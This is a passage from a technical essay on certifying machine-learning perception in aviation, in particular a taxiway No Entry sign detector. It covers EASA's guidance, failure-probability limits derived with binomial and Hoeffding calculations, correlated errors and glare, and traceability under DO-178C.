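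The proof assumes that each input has one correct answer, since w(x) depends only on x. It does not require two classes, so it also works for any other output that is simply right or wrong, but not for other kinds of loss. The squared-error score of 68.9 that Paul and colleagues reported for night images cannot be a probability, because it is greater than 1. To obtain a probability of failure for the runway alignment system, engineers would first have to decide how far off an estimate of position or heading must be to count as a failure.

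The result is close to a restatement, because both quantities are the long-run share of wrong outputs. It is still useful because it lets safety engineers and machine-learning engineers set and test the same number. But it cannot settle the dispute, since a critic can accept every step and still deny that the number belongs in a safety assessment.

### Whether aviation's reasons carry over

If a trained model has a failure probability, then in principle conventional software has one too, because a program with a coding error gives wrong outputs for some inputs, and those inputs occur with some frequency. Any reason for treating the two differently must concern whether engineers can estimate the probability and whether they need it.

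One difference between a conventional program and a learned detector is how developers handle errors. They normally correct any error they find in a program, so the failures they counted earlier provide little evidence about the corrected version. They expect to release a learned detector with a known share of wrong outputs. The tested version is the one that flies, so the test result still applies.

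Developers of a trained model also know more about its inputs than developers of a conventional program, who seldom know how often the program will encounter the conditions that expose an undiscovered error. Pai calls a careful description of the input distribution a key requirement of the ODD. Developers who meet this requirement have the p(x) needed for the calculation.

Engineers can also gain confidence in conventional software by checking the code against its requirements, which is much harder to do for a neural network. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyse. He says that statistical techniques could in theory be used instead, but that using them to evaluate safety-related software is controversial. Because inspecting the design provides less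 evidence, the safety argument has to rely more on measured performance.

One objection to failure rates for software applies fully to learned models, because testing alone cannot confirm a very low failure probability for either a program or a model. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need billions of hours of representative operation without a failure. EASA's guidance avoids this problem for now, because the agency will initially accept only machine-learning components that contain no items at assurance levels A or B. This generally leaves functions whose failures are major at worst, with targets of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ per flight hour. The refusal to assign failure rates to conventional software is therefore better justified for catastrophic failure conditions than for the minor ones of the braking system.

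### Limits of the figure

Nobody knows the true input distribution exactly, so developers estimate the failure probability from test data. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those data match real operation, and the estimate becomes outdated if conditions in service drift.

EASA points out that hardware assessments also face this kind of uncertainty, since failure-rate data are often too imprecise for accurate calculations. Existing guidance requires engineers to allow for that imprecision without compromising safety, and EASA wants the same caution for trained models. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an exact distribution, but hardware data often come from years of service with similar parts, and a new detector has no such history.

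Even with a perfectly known distribution, the failure probability is an average. If an airline collects equal numbers of images at the two airports in the example, it will measure a failure probability of 0.175, which is too high for one airport and too low for the other. At either airport, the detector misses every sign that is half covered in snow, so it does not protect a crew taxiing past such signs, whatever its average failure probability.

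A deterministic model can have a failure probability, but engineers cannot always use that figure as they would for hardware. Suppose they install two copies of the detector, each with a failure probability of 0.09. If both copies receive the same images, they miss the same signs, so the probability that both fail is still 0.09. Multiplying the figures, as engineers would for independent sensors, would wrongly give 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. EASA asks manufacturers that duplicate a function to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

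Pai also considers the objection that recommended practice for fault trees uses only hardware failures, each with a failure rate. He replies that the calculation needs only a probability for each event, and that he uses the tree to set requirements, not to verify that the finished system meets them. This justifies including the model in the tree. But the manufacturer must eventually show that the detector meets its limit, and must then defend its estimated failure probability.

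### EASA's position

EASA's 2024 concept paper keeps the usual approach for conventional software but makes an explicit exception for machine learning, citing new uncertainty from the statistical nature and complexity of learned models. EASA says manufacturers should draw up a taxonomy of the component's failures, then evaluate its possible failure modes and how to detect them. If the safety assessment must be quantitative, performance metrics should provide "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of those failure modes.

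EASA uses "failure rate" for hardware components and "probability of occurrence" for the failure modes of machine-learning components. This distinction is more precise than the wording in the mailing-list dispute, because test results give the share of outputs that are wrong, not failures per hour.

EASA suggests one way to obtain the probability. Developers measure the in-sample error, the error on the data used to build the model, with a metric that reflects the safety hazard. They then add an allowance for the generalisation gap, the difference between this error and the error on new data. For example, if a detector misses 2% of signs in the development data and the gap is at most one percentage point, the estimate for new data is at most 3%. EASA warns that these errors are averages, which manufacturers must take into account.

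In the guidance's worked procedure, engineers establish the failure modes, estimate their probabilities with a margin, and then analyse how post-processing changes those probabilities. Next, they look for parts of the ODD where error rates are unusually high and develop mitigations, such as changing the architecture or limiting use. In the example above, this search would reveal the errors on snow-covered signs that the average conceals.

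In a footnote on failure modes, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

The charge of contradiction therefore has some force, but less than it first appears to. EASA wrote in 2024 that engineers do not quantify the reliability of software, which is a weaker claim than that software has no failure rate. An agency can, without contradicting itself, ask for a reliability figure only where development assurance is not an adequate substitute. EASA does not fully explain why a model's wrong outputs should be given a probability and a program's should not, though the differences in testing and in knowledge of the inputs could be the reason.

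EASA has since published two further proposals. It opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA intends these specifications to implement parts of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, who say that the required risk assessment must cover "traditional system failure modes" as well as new hazards specific to AI. The specialists do not mention failure rates.

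The other proposal is Issue 3 of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026. According to EASA's announcement, Issue 3 builds on Issue 2 and adds more autonomous applications, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. The announcement does not state whether the guidance on failure probabilities has changed. EASA (2026) still listed Issue 3 as a proposal in the paper it prepared for a conference of aviation authorities that September.

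Reinforcement learning would require changes to the argument for a failure probability, though perhaps not to EASA's wording. Pai's definition of failure needs a correct output for every input. The developers of a collision-avoidance system trained this way would have to define failure differently, for example as a manoeuvre that breaks the rules of the air or brings two aircraft too close together.

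### Ladkin's demand for accuracy

Ladkin's 2024 paper criticises ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems, but does not discuss whether models have failure rates. The technical report describes an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm as something like a software library, with no safety role of its own.

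Ladkin objects that this does not describe adaptive control. In NASA's flight experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally when some control surfaces were unavailable. The learned part of that system is in the controller, and a wrong command can directly cause harm.

Ladkin concludes that an adaptive controller seems to need to be accurate on all inputs in its operational envelope. For a model that another program consults, engineers need to know which queries the program will make and whether the model is accurate on those. Taken literally, the requirement for all inputs demands a failure probability of zero, which no developer could expect to show for a camera-based sign detector. Ladkin does not claim that they could, and he leaves open how to express the requirement in terms of risk, which he calls "the big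 question".

His requirement for consulted models is closer to Pai's approach than it looks, because knowing which queries will occur means knowing which inputs have a probability above zero. Pai's calculation also requires knowing how often each input occurs.

Ladkin also calls a subject precise if questions about it have definite answers in the real world, and vague to the extent that they do not. Whether a medical scan is "normal", for example, is partly vague. Pai's definition does not allow for vagueness, because w(x) must be either 0 or 1 for every image. But if snow covers 90% of a sign, or the sign occupies four pixels, people may reasonably disagree about whether the detector should report it. The developers have to settle such cases in their labelling rules. If they label a doubtful sign "no sign", a non-detection counts as correct and the failure probability falls, although the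 crew are no safer.

### Failure modes without a rate

Engineers already describe failure modes without assigning rates, as in the FAA's windshear example. *Failure Modes in ML* (Hunter, 2019) is a reply on the System Safety list to a message in which Ladkin shared a taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes. Ladkin's message did not mention rates, and offered the taxonomy to people interested in how existing methods of analysis could adapt to new software techniques.

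An analyst can do much of a safety assessment with failure modes alone. For example, they can trace how low sun leads to a missing alert, classify the severity and assign an assurance level without knowing how often the detector misses signs.

When the assessment has to meet a numerical target, engineers who leave the model out of the fault tree, as they do with errors in conventional software, may omit the main cause of the failure condition. Suppose hardware faults cause a missing alert with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight, and the detector causes one with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight. A tree without the detector gives a probability of a missing alert that is about 100 times too low.

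An engineer who rejects failure rates for models can instead assume that the detector always fails when the aircraft needs it. The rest of the design must then meet the target without the detector. This assumption is consistent and safe, and it may suit a system with an independent backup. In the single-channel braking system, however, it would mean that the pilots never got an alert when they needed one, so the system could meet its target of 10⁻³ per flight hour only if they needed one rarely enough.

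A model's overall error probability is of little use unless it is broken down by failure mode. A detector that gives the wrong output for 1% of images may be missing signs, reporting signs that are not there, or both. Raising the threshold in the confirmation logic reduces false alerts but increases missed ones. EASA therefore asks for an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment.

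## From safety targets to limits on model error

A safety assessment limits how often a machine-learning component may fail per flight or per taxi operation, whereas developers measure a detector's errors per image. Pai notes that EASA's guidance does not explain how to convert a per-flight or per-operation limit into a per-image one. Werner and colleagues similarly find that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into material for developing the model. For the emergency braking system, Pai uses the safety target to derive a limit on missed images and the number of test images needed.

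### From a missed sign to missed images

In the fault tree, missed signs have a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai keeps the 2024 assessment's assumption that an aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average four-hour flight, so halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. If the aircraft passes one sign in each taxi operation, the component may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

The confirmation logic needs six detections in 12 images, so the component misses a sign when the detector misses it in seven or more. Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image. If p is the same for every image and the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

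P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight to 12 misses raise the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A component whose detector misses the sign in one image in ten would therefore miss one sign in 20,000.

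Pai plots the formula for several thresholds and finds that, with a threshold of six, the component reaches its limit when p is about 0.124. He requires the detector to stay at or below 0.1, which leaves a margin. Applying the same formula to the neighbouring thresholds gives:

| Detections needed | Misses that prevent confirmation | P(missed sign) at p = 0.1 | Highest p within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
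| 5 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |

The threshold also affects false alerts. Suppose a road sign looks so much like a No Entry sign that the detector reports it as one in 10% of images. By the same reasoning, the component falsely confirms a No Entry sign with a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ if it needs six detections and 4.3 × 10⁻³ if it needs five.

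Pai also limits the share of misses in a set of 12 to 0.187. He adds the average number of misses, 1.2, to one standard deviation, 1.04, and divides by 12. If the limit applies to every set, it conflicts with the other requirements. A detector with p = 0.1 misses three or more images, and so exceeds the limit, in about 11% of sets, yet the component still confirms the sign in nearly all of them. The figure makes more sense as a warning level.

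### The looser limit of 2024

Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at less demanding figures for the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a per-image miss probability of 0.19 and required only five detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare. They acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai considers the justification for their choices weak.

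The binomial formula gives a 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign when the miss probability is 0.19 and the threshold is five. This is twice Pai's limit and equal to the budget before halving. Halving the budget lowers the highest acceptable miss probability at a threshold of five to 0.17. Raising the threshold to six lowers it to 0.12, and Pai's margin reduces it to 0.1. The higher threshold therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between 0.19 and 0.1.

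### How many test images

Because developers can only estimate the generalisation error from test data, Pai sets two limits. The true generalisation error must be no more than 0.124, and in testing the detector must miss the sign in no more than 10% of the images that contain it.

Hoeffding's inequality then determines the size of the test. It bounds the chance that an average measured on a sample is far from the true average. The chance of a difference greater than ε is at most δ if the number of independent samples, n, satisfies:

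n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to half the gap between his two limits, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives 7.6009 ÷ 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images. If developers measure a miss rate of 0.1 on that many images, they can be confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.112.

Pai chooses δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. The two numbers are not comparable, because δ is the chance that a sample gives a misleading result and the safety objective is the chance that the alert malfunctions.

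Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number of images. For a miss rate near 0.1 and the same ε and δ, the approximation would require about 6,800.

Both figures are counts of independent images from a representative distribution, so 12 images of the same sign on one approach count as fewer than 12. A single miss rate can also combine many conditions. *Runway Sign Classifier* requires images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 possible combinations.

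Those requirements cover only distances from 10 to 16 metres. At 30 knots, the braking system has to confirm a sign while the aircraft is still about 66 metres away. A miss rate measured on images taken at 10 to 16 metres would be weak evidence of how well the braking system works, however many images the developers used.

### When successive images are alike

Pai accepts the main objection to the binomial formula, which is that successive images from one camera are correlated, so the detector's errors on them are not independent.

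The effect can be large. In every row of this illustration, the detector misses the sign in 10% of images on average:

| How the 12 images behave | What prevents confirmation | P(missed sign) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent images | Seven missed images | 0.00005 |
| Six independent pairs of identical images | Four missed pairs | 0.0013 |
| Four independent groups of three identical images | Three missed groups | 0.0037 |
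| 12 identical images | One miss, repeated 12 times | 0.1 |

In the last row, the component misses signs 500 times as often as its limit allows, although the detector meets the requirement of 0.1. If all 12 images were always identical, the detector could miss only two in 10,000 for the component to stay within its limit.

How strongly the errors are linked depends on their cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) discuss this in *The missing link* for a self-driving car that misjudges an oncoming car's position. They consider errors caused by rain or snowfall independent from one image to the next, but expect errors caused by the other car's reflective surface to recur in every image. Snow falling in front of a No Entry sign resembles the first case, and snow stuck to the sign resembles the second.

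*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection until that frequency reached about 75%. Even a car with a low detection probability could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

Pai replies that he uses the binomial model to set requirements, not to verify them. Testers must check the component against all ten of his requirements, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, on realistic, correlated images. He adds that random errors lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. From this he concludes that a component meeting the requirements will also meet the safety target.

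The first part of the reply is sound. A component that passes a valid test against the original limit meets that limit, whatever model the developers used to choose the threshold.

The second part does not justify relying on the per-image limit alone. A detector that always misses one sign in ten and never misses the others has a per-image miss rate of 0.1, but the component that uses it still misses 10% of signs. The per-image limit is also not strictly necessary. A detector that missed every third image would have a miss rate of 0.33 but never lose a sign, because each set of 12 images would contain only four misses. The limit is a reasonable starting point for design, but the evidence for safety has to come from tests on whole image sequences.

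A stricter rule, which counts a single miss in the critical part of the image as hazardous, avoids the independence assumption. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this rule to a car approaching a stopped vehicle, even though a crash requires 14 missed detections, nine before the tracking software loses the vehicle and five more before a collision becomes unavoidable. In the braking system, such a rule would forbid the isolated errors that the confirmation logic is designed to tolerate.

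### How glare can break the target

The following calculation is an illustration, not taken from Pai's paper. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 10% of images in ordinary encounters and 50% in encounters affected by glare. Suppose also that the images within each encounter are independent, which favours the detector.

The binomial formula gives a probability of missing the sign of 0.00005 in ordinary conditions and 0.39 in glare. A fivefold increase in missed images thus makes a missed sign about 7,700 times as likely. If g is the share of encounters with glare, the overall probability is:

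P(missed sign) = (1 − g) × 0.00005 + g × 0.387

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when g is about 0.00039, or 1 encounter in 2,600. The average per-image miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.00039 × 0.4, or 0.10016. A test with a tolerance of 0.012 could not detect a change this small. About ten of Pai's 26,393 test images would contain glare, and the detector would miss about five of them instead of one.

The critical share depends on how badly glare affects the detector:

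| Per-image miss probability in glare | P(missed sign) in glare | Target fails if glare affects more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0039 | 1 encounter in 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 1 encounter in 260 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1 encounter in 2,600 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 encounter in 6,700 |

If 1% of encounters had glare that raised the per-image miss probability to 0.5, the component would miss about 0.4% of signs, 20 times its limit. The average miss rate per image would be 0.104, still below Pai's limit of 0.124 on the generalisation error.

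Developers can use a hazard catalogue to decide which conditions to record for each test image. The data requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* include dawn and dusk but not the direction of the sun, so testers could not use those categories to calculate a separate miss rate for glare. They would also need to know how often glare occurs, and the FAA's table of accepted probabilities has no figure for low sun.

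With both numbers, developers could set a limit on the miss rate in glare. If glare affected 1% of encounters and the detector had a miss rate of 0.1 in all others, its miss rate in glare would have to be at most about 0.25. If the detector could not meet this limit, developers would have to change the design or exclude glare from the operational design domain.

Salay and colleagues divide errors by condition in this way, and suggest CV-HAZOP as a source of conditions. Their detector looks for a stopped car in laser scans, and they assume that 14 misses in up to 55 scans cause a crash. They separate crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from ordinary ones:

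| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Miss rate with 99% confidence margin | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Highest likely share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the probability of 14 misses | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although they make up at most 4.3% of scenes and the detector performed slightly better in them. Their share is high because 67 scans leave a wide margin of uncertainty, which the binomial formula magnifies. At the measured rate of 0.045, the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene would be about 10⁻⁷, not the 2 × 10⁻³ used in the calculation. The large share therefore reflects a shortage of data rather than a known weakness of the detector. Developers with only a few dozen images of glare would have the same problem.

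*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, also proposes more than one limit. For models that estimate a quantity, such as an aircraft's position, it adds a local error requirement and an operational tolerance to the usual global requirement. The sign detector also needs a local limit, because its global error hardly changes when glare makes it miss the safety target.

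Pai suggests dividing the permitted generalisation error of 0.124 into one share for abnormal inputs and another for the rest. This would draw attention to conditions such as glare. But both shares would still be averages over all images, so developers would also need a miss rate for each important condition.

### Catalogue entries outside the calculation

Pai makes four simplifying assumptions, each of which removes a class of catalogue entries:

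| Assumption | Entries removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works normally, is calibrated and stable, and captures the scene faithfully | Problems with the optics, electronics or mounting | Vibration blurs the sign |
| The scene contains nothing that resembles a No Entry sign | Similar objects, and training errors that matter only when such objects appear | The detector reports a road sign beside the taxiway |
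| Images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order | Transmission and timing errors | The detector receives an old image again |
| Pre-processing adds no unwanted information | Errors and attacks that alter the image before detection | Sharpening creates false edges around the sign |

Some of the remaining entries are conditions that hide or alter a real sign, such as snow, fog and worn paint. The others are weaknesses in the data or model that make the detector miss the sign. Glare also remains if the first assumption allows for overexposed images.

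The excluded entries can change the result. For example, a transmission fault that delivers each image three times leaves only four different images in a set of 12. With a per-image miss rate of 0.1, the probability of missing the sign rises from 0.00005 to at least 0.0037, even if the four images are independent.

A manufacturer would have to cover these entries elsewhere in the safety assessment. If it reserved half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit for them, the highest acceptable per-image miss probability would fall from 0.124 to about 0.11. The requirement of 0.1 would still be strict enough, but less than half of the margin would remain. For false detections, Pai proposes a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes.

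### Testing whole encounters

Testers can avoid assuming that images are independent by counting missed signs instead of missed images. If the component misses no signs in n independent encounters, the test supports a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence when (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This requires about 15,000 encounters, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. If the component misses one sign, the test requires about 24,000 encounters. By the same calculation, the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support its limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach.

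A component that meets its limit can still fail such a test. For p = 0.1, the binomial formula gives a 0.00005 probability of missing a sign. A component with that true probability has a 53% chance of missing at least one sign in 15,000 encounters. Developers who want to pass at the first attempt therefore need a better detector than the limit requires.

The encounters must also be independent. Taxiing past the same snow-covered sign 100 times provides much less information than passing 100 different signs. A simulator can easily produce varied encounters, but the manufacturer then has to show that the detector misses simulated signs about as often as real ones.

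A test of whole encounters will reveal the effect of glare if glare is as common in the test as in service. If glare affected 1% of 15,000 encounters, the component in the earlier example would miss about 58 signs in glare. But if the test crews taxied only around midday, they might see no glare, and the component could pass.

Testers could instead collect encounters with glare separately. Suppose glare affects 1% of encounters in service and they allocate half of the limit to it. The component may then miss up to 1% of signs in glare. About 300 encounters with glare and no misses would support that rate at 95% confidence. The other half of the limit would require about 30,000 encounters without glare and no misses, twice as many as the single test. Confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90%, because each test has its own 5% risk of error.

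## Traceability in the standards

A separate test for glare supports certification only if the manufacturer can show why the test exists, which images it used and which version of the detector it tested. Engineers show this through traceability, which means recording the links between a requirement, its implementation and the evidence that the requirement is met. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions. Conventional avionics software has long-established rules for them. Regulators, standards bodies and researchers have proposed several replacements for trained models, but most are still drafts or research in October 2026.

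### Requirements, code and tests in DO-178C

Under DO-178C, developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then refine them into a software architecture and low-level requirements. A low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code "without further information". *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a trace can be as simple as the requirement's number in a comment above a function.

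The braking controller in the emergency braking system is conventional software, so its records might read:

- High-level requirement 12: the controller shall send an alert when the component confirms a No Entry sign.
- Low-level requirement 31, from requirement 12: when the "confirmed" signal changes from 0 to 1, the controller shall send alert code 7 within 50 milliseconds.
- Code: the function that sends the alert, with the comment "31".
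- Test, from requirement 31: change the signal to 1 and check that code 7 arrives in time.

Reviewers trace requirements to code to find missing functions, and trace code back to requirements to find unintended ones. If requirement 31 has no code, someone probably forgot to write it. Now suppose a programmer made the controller suppress alerts below 5 knots to simplify a bench test, and left the change in. A reviewer who starts from the code will question this change because no requirement calls for it.

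DO-178C does not require developers to trace the software architecture back to a high-level requirement, because the architecture is a design decision. It also does not prescribe the order of the work, so developers may write code before requirements, provided that the final set is consistent. Aravantinos and Diehl add that tracing makes engineers think about why the code is there and helps assessors find weak points, but does not prove the code correct.

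Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. Code that no test runs may not trace to any requirement.

### Why trained weights break the links

The sign detector's program is short. It repeatedly multiplies and adds numbers, layer by layer, and engineers can trace it to a requirement in the usual way. But the detector's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numerical parameters set in training. Aravantinos and Diehl class these as memory contents rather than code.

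Suppose one of the detector's weights is 0.037. No low-level requirement specifies that value, and nobody can say what the detector would do wrong without it. Software could link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, but a reviewer would still not know what the weight is for.

Traceability also fails when developers try to refine requirements, because they cannot break "detect a No Entry sign" into steps that a programmer could write. If they could, they would not need a neural network. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore attribute the problem more to the kind of function that developers give neural networks than to the networks themselves.

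Structural coverage does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. For example, a tester could reach full coverage of a sign detector with one picture of an empty taxiway that contains no signs.

### Tracing the data and the developers' decisions

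Aravantinos and Diehl looked for the items in neural-network development that play the same roles as those in DO-178C:

| Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code and trained weights |
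| High-level tests | Validation and test data, without an expectation that every test passes |
| Low-level tests | None |

The learning configuration includes the loss function, the training settings, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware. The learning configuration, the training data and the architecture should together determine the trained network uniquely. They replace low-level requirements because they contain everything the training software needs to produce the network, just as low-level requirements contain everything a programmer needs to write the code.

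Linking the training data to a high-level requirement is easy but uninformative. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every image of a town traces to it, so the link does not justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. The division is too coarse to be useful if too many images trace to one part, and too fine for developers to cover if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl do not specify how many images are too many, and they let developers adjust the divisions after seeing the data.

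One proposal for the weights and the architecture is to trace the engineers' decisions. Developers arrive at a network by trying a design, measuring it and trying again. The record for each new version would therefore link to the previous version and include the measured results of both and the reason for the change. For example, engineers might record that version 14 added a layer and reduced missed signs from 12% to 10%.

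This record shows whether each change improved the chosen metric, so its value for safety depends on that metric. For example, version 14 might miss fewer signs overall but more signs in glare. Aravantinos and Diehl require a single metric but allow it to combine several measures, so developers could include the miss rate in glare as one of them.

Developers could cheat by hiding their failed attempts and presenting the last version as the first. To prevent this, an authority could require them to start from an approved simple network and change it in small steps. But some designs improve only after developers add several layers, so such a rule might exclude good networks. A full development history could also reveal trade secrets to the other companies working on the aircraft.

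SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published it with the anonymous reviews. One reviewer thought the paper would start useful discussions. Another considered it immature and found the domain coverage model very similar to an operational design domain (ODD). A third objected that the model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The third reviewer is correct on this point, because a link from an image to a requirement shows only that developers supplied a relevant example, and tests are needed to show what the network learned from it.

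The paper leaves out hazard analysis and the links between software and system requirements. For a hazard catalogue, developers need both.

### Low sun from catalogue to monitor

Developers can fill these gaps with the ODD table and the error limits described earlier. The following records trace the CV-HAZOP entry for low sun through the whole chain. The figures are invented, except for the 25% limit, which follows from the earlier calculation for glare in 1% of encounters.

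| Record | Content | Links back to |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | The sun is ahead of the aircraft and overexposes part of the image | CV-HAZOP, entry 45 |
| ODD parameter | Sun in the camera's view: yes or no, with "yes" in 1% of encounters | Catalogue entry |
| Data requirement | At least 2,000 training images and 400 independent test images of No Entry signs with the sun in view | ODD parameter |
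| Labelled images | Image files, each marked "No Entry" and "sun in view" | Data requirement |
| Model requirement | The detector misses the sign in at most 25% of images with the sun in view | ODD parameter and the component's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Test result | Version 14 misses 80 of 400 signs, or 20% | Model requirement and test images |
| Runtime monitor | The system tells the crew that the alert is unavailable if more of the image is overexposed than in any test image | ODD parameter and test images |

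With 80 misses in 400 independent images, the true miss rate is below about 24% at 95% confidence, so version 14 narrowly meets the 25% requirement. That limit assumes that errors within an encounter are independent, so the manufacturer would also need to test whole encounters and keep a separate record of that test.

Reviewers can start from the catalogue to find missing work. For example, CV-HAZOP's entry for a light source behind the camera might have no ODD parameter. They can also start from the training images to find material that does not belong. If 300 images show signs in visibility below the ODD's limit, no data requirement covers them, and the developers must justify or remove them.

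Reviewers cannot start from a weight and trace it back to a requirement. The detector might have learned to respond to red-and-white barriers, and the chain would not reveal this because nobody wrote a requirement or collected images for barriers. Tests would expose the behaviour only if they happened to include barriers. The replacement chain therefore helps reviewers find missing functions but is unlikely to reveal unintended ones.

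### What a reviewer can check

Each link has a part that a reviewer can check against records and a part that depends on judgement:

| Link | Checkable | A matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry to ODD parameter | Each entry has a parameter or a recorded reason for having none | Whether the parameter captures the difficulty |
| ODD parameter to data requirement | Each permitted value has a requirement | How many images are enough, and how varied they must be |
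| Data requirement to images | The number of images with the right markings, and a sample of the markings | Whether the images resemble real operation |
| Training images to model | The exact data and settings behind each version | What the model learned from them |
| Safety limit to model requirement | The arithmetic | The assumed frequency of glare and independence of errors |
| Model requirement to test result | The result, by running the test again | Whether the images are independent |
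| Test images to monitor | Whether the monitor reacts at the set level | Whether overexposure is a good sign of danger |

A set of links can be complete but still inadequate. The parameter "sun in view" is "no" both when the sun is behind the aircraft and when it reflects off a wet taxiway. If developers link all three kinds of glare to this parameter, every catalogue entry has a link and every count is correct, but two of the kinds have no images of their own.

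Someone who knows taxiing, cameras or the model has to notice that the parameter is too crude, because more records would not solve the problem. Paul and colleagues assign this task to a group that includes the customer, safety engineers, AI engineers and the authority. They want the whole group to agree on the operating conditions in the detail each member needs.

The link from training images to the model is easy to neglect because it seems trivial. Aravantinos and Diehl warn that developers can easily lose track of which version of a dataset produced which network. If someone corrects 200 labels after training, the records describe data that the model was not trained on.

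### EASA's learning assurance

EASA extends development assurance to trained models through "learning assurance", which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and be sufficiently robust and able to generalise to new inputs.

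EASA's concept paper expresses this as numbered objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, several correspond to links in the chain:

- DM-07 and DM-08 concern the quality of the data. Developers define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for their application, and verify the data against it.
- LM-02 and LM-05 concern performance. Developers choose suitable metrics and test the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions.
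- LM-04 requires measurable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data.
- LM-06 concerns conversion for the aircraft's hardware. Developers document each change and show that it does not degrade the model.

EASA also expects developers to document the process from raw data to the installed model, so that an engineer can trace how each version was produced. If a crew reported that the model had missed a sign, an investigator could identify the model version, find its training data and count the images that resembled the scene. EASA draws this work as a second V below the usual V of the development process, forming a W.

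Of the approaches compared here, learning assurance covers the middle of the chain most closely. An analyst still has to choose the ODD parameters for low sun at the start of the chain. Where developers cannot fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (NPA 2025-07) would move this approach from guidance towards regulation. Its proposed specifications respond to the Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They apply to Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works in a team with them. A braking system that only alerts the crew would probably be Level 1, and one that applied the brakes under the pilots' supervision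 would be Level 2.

Halldale describes the proposed requirements as independent of technology. Such requirements can oblige a manufacturer to justify its data, but they are unlikely to mention glare or overexposed pixels. More specific direction would have to come from an industry standard or the manufacturer's agreement with the authority.

### ARP6983/ED-324

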